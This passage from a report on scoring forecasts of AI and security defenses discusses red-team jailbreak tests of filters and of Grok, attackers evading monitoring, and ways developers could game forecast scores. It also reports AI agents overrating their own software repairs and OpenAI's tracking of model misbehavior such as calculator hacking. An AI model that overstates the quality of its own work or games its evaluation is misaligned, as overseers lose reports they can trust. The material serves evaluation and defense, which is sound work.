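A developer can instead score the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that a capable attacker will get past its safeguards in a given year, a 10% chance that its monitoring will then miss the attacker, and a 10% chance that the attacker will go on to cause serious harm. Multiplying these gives 0.1%.

Outside testers can attack the safeguards every month. Staff can also create accounts that imitate attackers and count how many the monitoring finds. If the testers get past the safeguards 60% of the time, the developer should raise its overall estimate to 0.6%, long before any catastrophe. It should also test its monitoring on the attacks that beat the safeguards, because one trick may defeat both. The estimate for the last step remains a matter of judgment, and good scores on the first two estimates don't show that it is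 right.

Twenty tests can be enough to expose a large error. If a security team estimates a 10% chance of a break-in before each of 20 independent tests, but the true chance is 40%, the testers have a 95% chance of getting in at least five times. If the team's estimate were right, that would happen only 4% of the time. Smaller errors, such as estimating 30% when the true chance is 40%, would take far more tests to detect.

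A bank's security team could forecast many things, including how many staff will click on next month's test email, whether a red team will obtain an administrator's password, and how many hours an intruder will go unnoticed.

AI developers can also count misbehavior in ordinary conversations, though even large samples miss the rarest kinds. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that future versions of their method could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

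### What a scoreable claim needs

A claim about a defense needs five things before anyone can score it.

| Part of the claim | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The model resists jailbreaks | One method gets useful answers to at least six of eight listed requests about hacking |
| Attacker's budget | Expert testers | Three testers with a customer's access, 40 hours each and $20,000 of computing |
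| Deadline | For the foreseeable future | By March 1 |
| Judge | Our evaluation | Two graders from an outside laboratory, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Probability | Unlikely | 30%, recorded before the test |

The event being forecast needs the most careful definition, because testers use "universal jailbreak" to mean different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's filters in which a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all eight target requests. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI required success on about three quarters of the requests in a single domain. A method that worked on seven of eight requests could therefore meet FAR.AI's threshold and fail the other test, so a forecast of "no universal jailbreak" could be right under one definition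 and wrong under the other.

The claim also has to name the domain, because a new version can be harder to break in only one. When FAR.AI's expert attacked two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok, none of the universal jailbreaks in biology that had worked on Grok 4.3 worked on the newer Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The attacker's budget is hard to check if testers report their own hours, as participants did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They may forget time spent thinking about the problem, or may want to look quick. Login records and the number of requests sent are better evidence, although they miss work done elsewhere. It can also be hard to decide what counts as an attempt. Some participants in that study may have used their free access for other purposes, so the researchers counted requests only from users whom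 the filters had refused more than 5% of the time.

The judge should be independent of the developer and use grading rules written before it sees any answers. If the judge is an AI model, the claim should include the model's version, because a different version might classify the same answers differently.

A developer can keep its forecast private until after the test and still prove that it made the forecast beforehand. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast document that reveals nothing about the contents. After the test, it releases the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the document is unchanged.

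The developer should also say in advance what will happen if it changes the safeguard partway through the test or the testers don't finish. Without such a rule, it could invalidate any test that was going badly.

### Ways to get a good score without good judgment

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only when the score is what the forecaster cares about, and it applies only to the questions someone chose to ask. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) distinguishes between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. An organization that wants both needs a scoring formula and rules about the questions, the testers and the records.

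The simplest way to improve a score is to answer easy questions. Suppose the developer from the worked example adds 90 forecasts giving a 1% chance that a beginner will break its model within a minute, and none does. Its mean Brier score falls from 0.576 to 0.058, although its judgment about expert attacks hasn't changed. Someone else should choose the questions, or the developer should compare its score with a simple base-rate forecast on the same questions. Mellers and colleagues let forecasters pick which questions to answer, so they compared each person only with others who had answered the same question.

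A forecast of whether testers will break a safeguard can be accurate but useless if the testers go easy on the developer. A developer that hires a weak red team and forecasts a 5% chance that the team will succeed may be honest and perfectly calibrated, but the low number reflects the team's weakness more than the safeguard's strength. To avoid this, an outside body could choose the testers.

Withholding results can completely hide a developer's overconfidence. Suppose a developer forecasts a 20% chance that testers will break its safeguards in each of 20 tests, and they succeed in ten. The developer's mean Brier score is 0.34. If it publishes all ten tests in which the safeguards held but only two of the breaks, its score improves to 0.14 and the published break rate is 17%, close to the forecast. To prevent this, the developer could register every test before it starts and count any missing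 result as a break.

Other rewards may also matter more to the forecaster than the score. Suppose the bank's manager believes the risk is 30% but reports 5%. That raises her expected Brier score by 0.0625. If the bank reduces her bonus by $10,000 times her score, the lie costs her $625 on average. If a reassuring forecast lets the bank launch a product and earns her $50,000, the scoring rule is unlikely to keep her honest. Taking forecasts from people who gain nothing from the launch would help.

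A forecaster who controls the defense can also change the outcome. Someone who has forecast a 90% chance of a break-in gets a better score by leaving the security hole open. The bank should therefore judge the repair work separately from the forecasts.

Contests can bring back the incentive to deny risks, even when the forecasts don't affect anything else. Researchers had ranked earthquake models using a contest score in which the forecasters in effect bet against one another. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is not proper with three or more contestants. Suppose the true risk is 1% and two contestants each say 4%. The third can expect to win about a quarter more by saying 0% than by saying 1%, because the contestant who differs most from the others in the right direction scores highest. A company that wants to rank its forecasters should give each one a Brier or log score that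 doesn't depend on what the others said.

### Feedback

Scores can also improve future forecasts if people learn from them. Weather forecasters provide the main evidence from professionals at work. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) describes an experiment in the Dutch town of Zierikzee that compared forecasts from a first and a second year. Later researchers count it among the field studies in which feedback on calibration worked. But the forecasters also had another year of experience by the second year, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

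In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them feedback before the last three. Calibration feedback told people how often events had happened when they gave a particular probability, such as 80%. It improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. People who only see outcomes usually learn less, perhaps because they react to random variation.

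Feedback can also reduce overconfidence in ranges. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants gave ranges for future values in a series of numbers, then received feedback and gave ranges for new series. They were overconfident at first and significantly less so afterward. The finance executives described earlier kept giving narrow ranges for years, even though they could look up the stock market's return at any time. This may be because nobody regularly showed them how often their ranges had missed.

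### Training and teams

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers who competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2013, volunteers forecast 199 political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned the volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team.

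The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period each question was open. The project used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are twice what they would be on the scale used above.

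| | Year 1, alone | Year 1, in a team | Year 2, alone | Year 2, in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Probability training | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Training improved these scores by 8 to 13%, and working in teams improved them by 17 to 22%. Together they improved scores by 25% in the first year and 28% in the second. The team effect includes some extra training, since team members also learned how to share information and criticize one another's reasoning. In the second year, however, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in a question's first week (0.40 against 0.38, where lower is better), and the two did equally well in its last week.

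*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the experiment for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which lessons they had used. Those who said they had compared the question with similar past cases made more accurate forecasts. This approach, often called the outside view, starts with what usually happens rather than with the details of the case. The evidence for it is only a correlation, and forecasters may have used past cases mainly on questions where good ones were easy to find.

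A gain of this size would do little for an organization whose forecasts are badly wrong. In the worked example, a 10% improvement from training would lower the developer's score from 0.576 to about 0.52, while replacing its 2% forecasts with the 90% base rate would lower it to 0.33. Training may lead people to look up the base rate, but a company could also require every forecast to start from a base rate.

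Training improved calibration, but the statistical evidence that it improved resolution was stronger. People remained somewhat overconfident with or without training, and did worst when they said they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, partly because people didn't go back and revise them. Those made in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time.

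The most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, worked together in the second year. Their score in the middle two weeks was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for trained teams. This difference doesn't show how much other people would gain from joining such a team, because the researchers selected the members for their skill. Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

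Good forecasters can do badly on a single question. One question was whether a deadly clash involving government forces would happen in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. Three weeks before the deadline, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower is better. A company that punished its security team for one such surprise might teach the team to exaggerate every risk.

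These results may not carry over fully to organizations that judge their own defenses. The participants were volunteers who were paid the same whatever their accuracy, and their jobs didn't depend on the outcomes they forecast. A head of security who argued for buying a filter has more reason to ignore the lessons. *Simple Risk Analysis*, a guide for security teams, recommends such training and says research suggests it will "drastically improve the reliability of our forecasts". That overstates an improvement of 6 to 11%, though a gain of that size is worth an hour of training.

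Frank (2020), in *Using Calibration to Help Overcome Information Security Overconfidence*, proposed testing calibration as a remedy for employees who overestimate their ability to prevent security breaches, using both simple and more sophisticated security tasks. The paper reports no results, so it doesn't show how much calibration would help.

### AI agents told to look for faults

A company can reduce an AI agent's overconfidence more easily than a person's, by changing the agent's instructions. Kaddour and colleagues, whose agents greatly overrated their own software repairs, also told the reviewing agents to search for bugs before estimating the chance that a repair was correct. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success, weighted across levels of confidence, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Brier scores also improved.

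| Model | Ordinary review | Told to find bugs | Constant forecast at the actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Claude succeeded on 27% of such tasks. The last column shows that predicting 27% every time would have scored better than Claude's own estimates for each repair, even those it made after looking for bugs.

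The new instructions seem to have made the GPT agent more pessimistic without helping it tell good repairs from bad ones. Its confidence fell by an average of 0.11 for good repairs and 0.12 for bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues got a far better result by leaving the instructions alone and adjusting the agent's stated probabilities with a formula fitted to results, which cut the calibration gap to 0.01. Fitting the formula requires a record of past successes and failures, and the formula could become inaccurate if the tasks or the model change.

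Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that they detected some real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is cheap if it prevents even a few bad repairs.

The instructions also made disagreement between models more informative. When the three models estimated their chances before starting work, all three agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they reviewed finished repairs for bugs, they agreed 44% of the time, and 38% of those shared judgments were right. Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a repair works.

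### Who publishes scored forecasts

Only the study of weather forecasters tested a correction on professionals doing their normal work, and none of these experiments asked people how well their own organization's defenses would hold. No AI developer or security team seems to publish scored forecasts of whether attackers will get past its own defenses, though a longer search might find one.

OpenAI has come closest, with the predictions of GPT-5.4's misbehavior described earlier. Williams and colleagues chose in advance to grade them with a version of the log score. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare the forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The new forecasts were more accurate for six of the nine and had a better average score (p = 0.047).

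Across several releases, the method was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a rate of misbehavior rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, its forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests, on the kinds of content that both methods covered. But overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

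The project shows why the choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. Over 100,000 replies, OpenAI's 21-fold error on calculator hacking adds about 73 to the total log penalty but only about 0.01 to the total Brier score, so a developer using the Brier score would hardly have noticed the error.

These forecasts concern how a model behaves with ordinary users. OpenAI did not forecast whether skilled attackers would break its safeguards, how long they would need or whether its monitoring would catch them.

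Security specialists have held public forecasting contests, but not on how their own employers' defenses would perform. The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, which ended in June 2023, asked more than three dozen questions on topics such as government policy, ransomware and industry statistics, according to Lawfare. A talk summary published by SANS says that cyber forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, often lack a repeatable process and "demonstrated accuracy".

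Legal risk may be one reason developers don't publish their forecasts, though this is conjecture. If a developer publishes a 60% chance that its defenses will be broken and releases the model anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer could use the forecast against it in court. The developer could instead keep individual forecasts private and have an outside auditor hold the records, check the results and publish only the scores.
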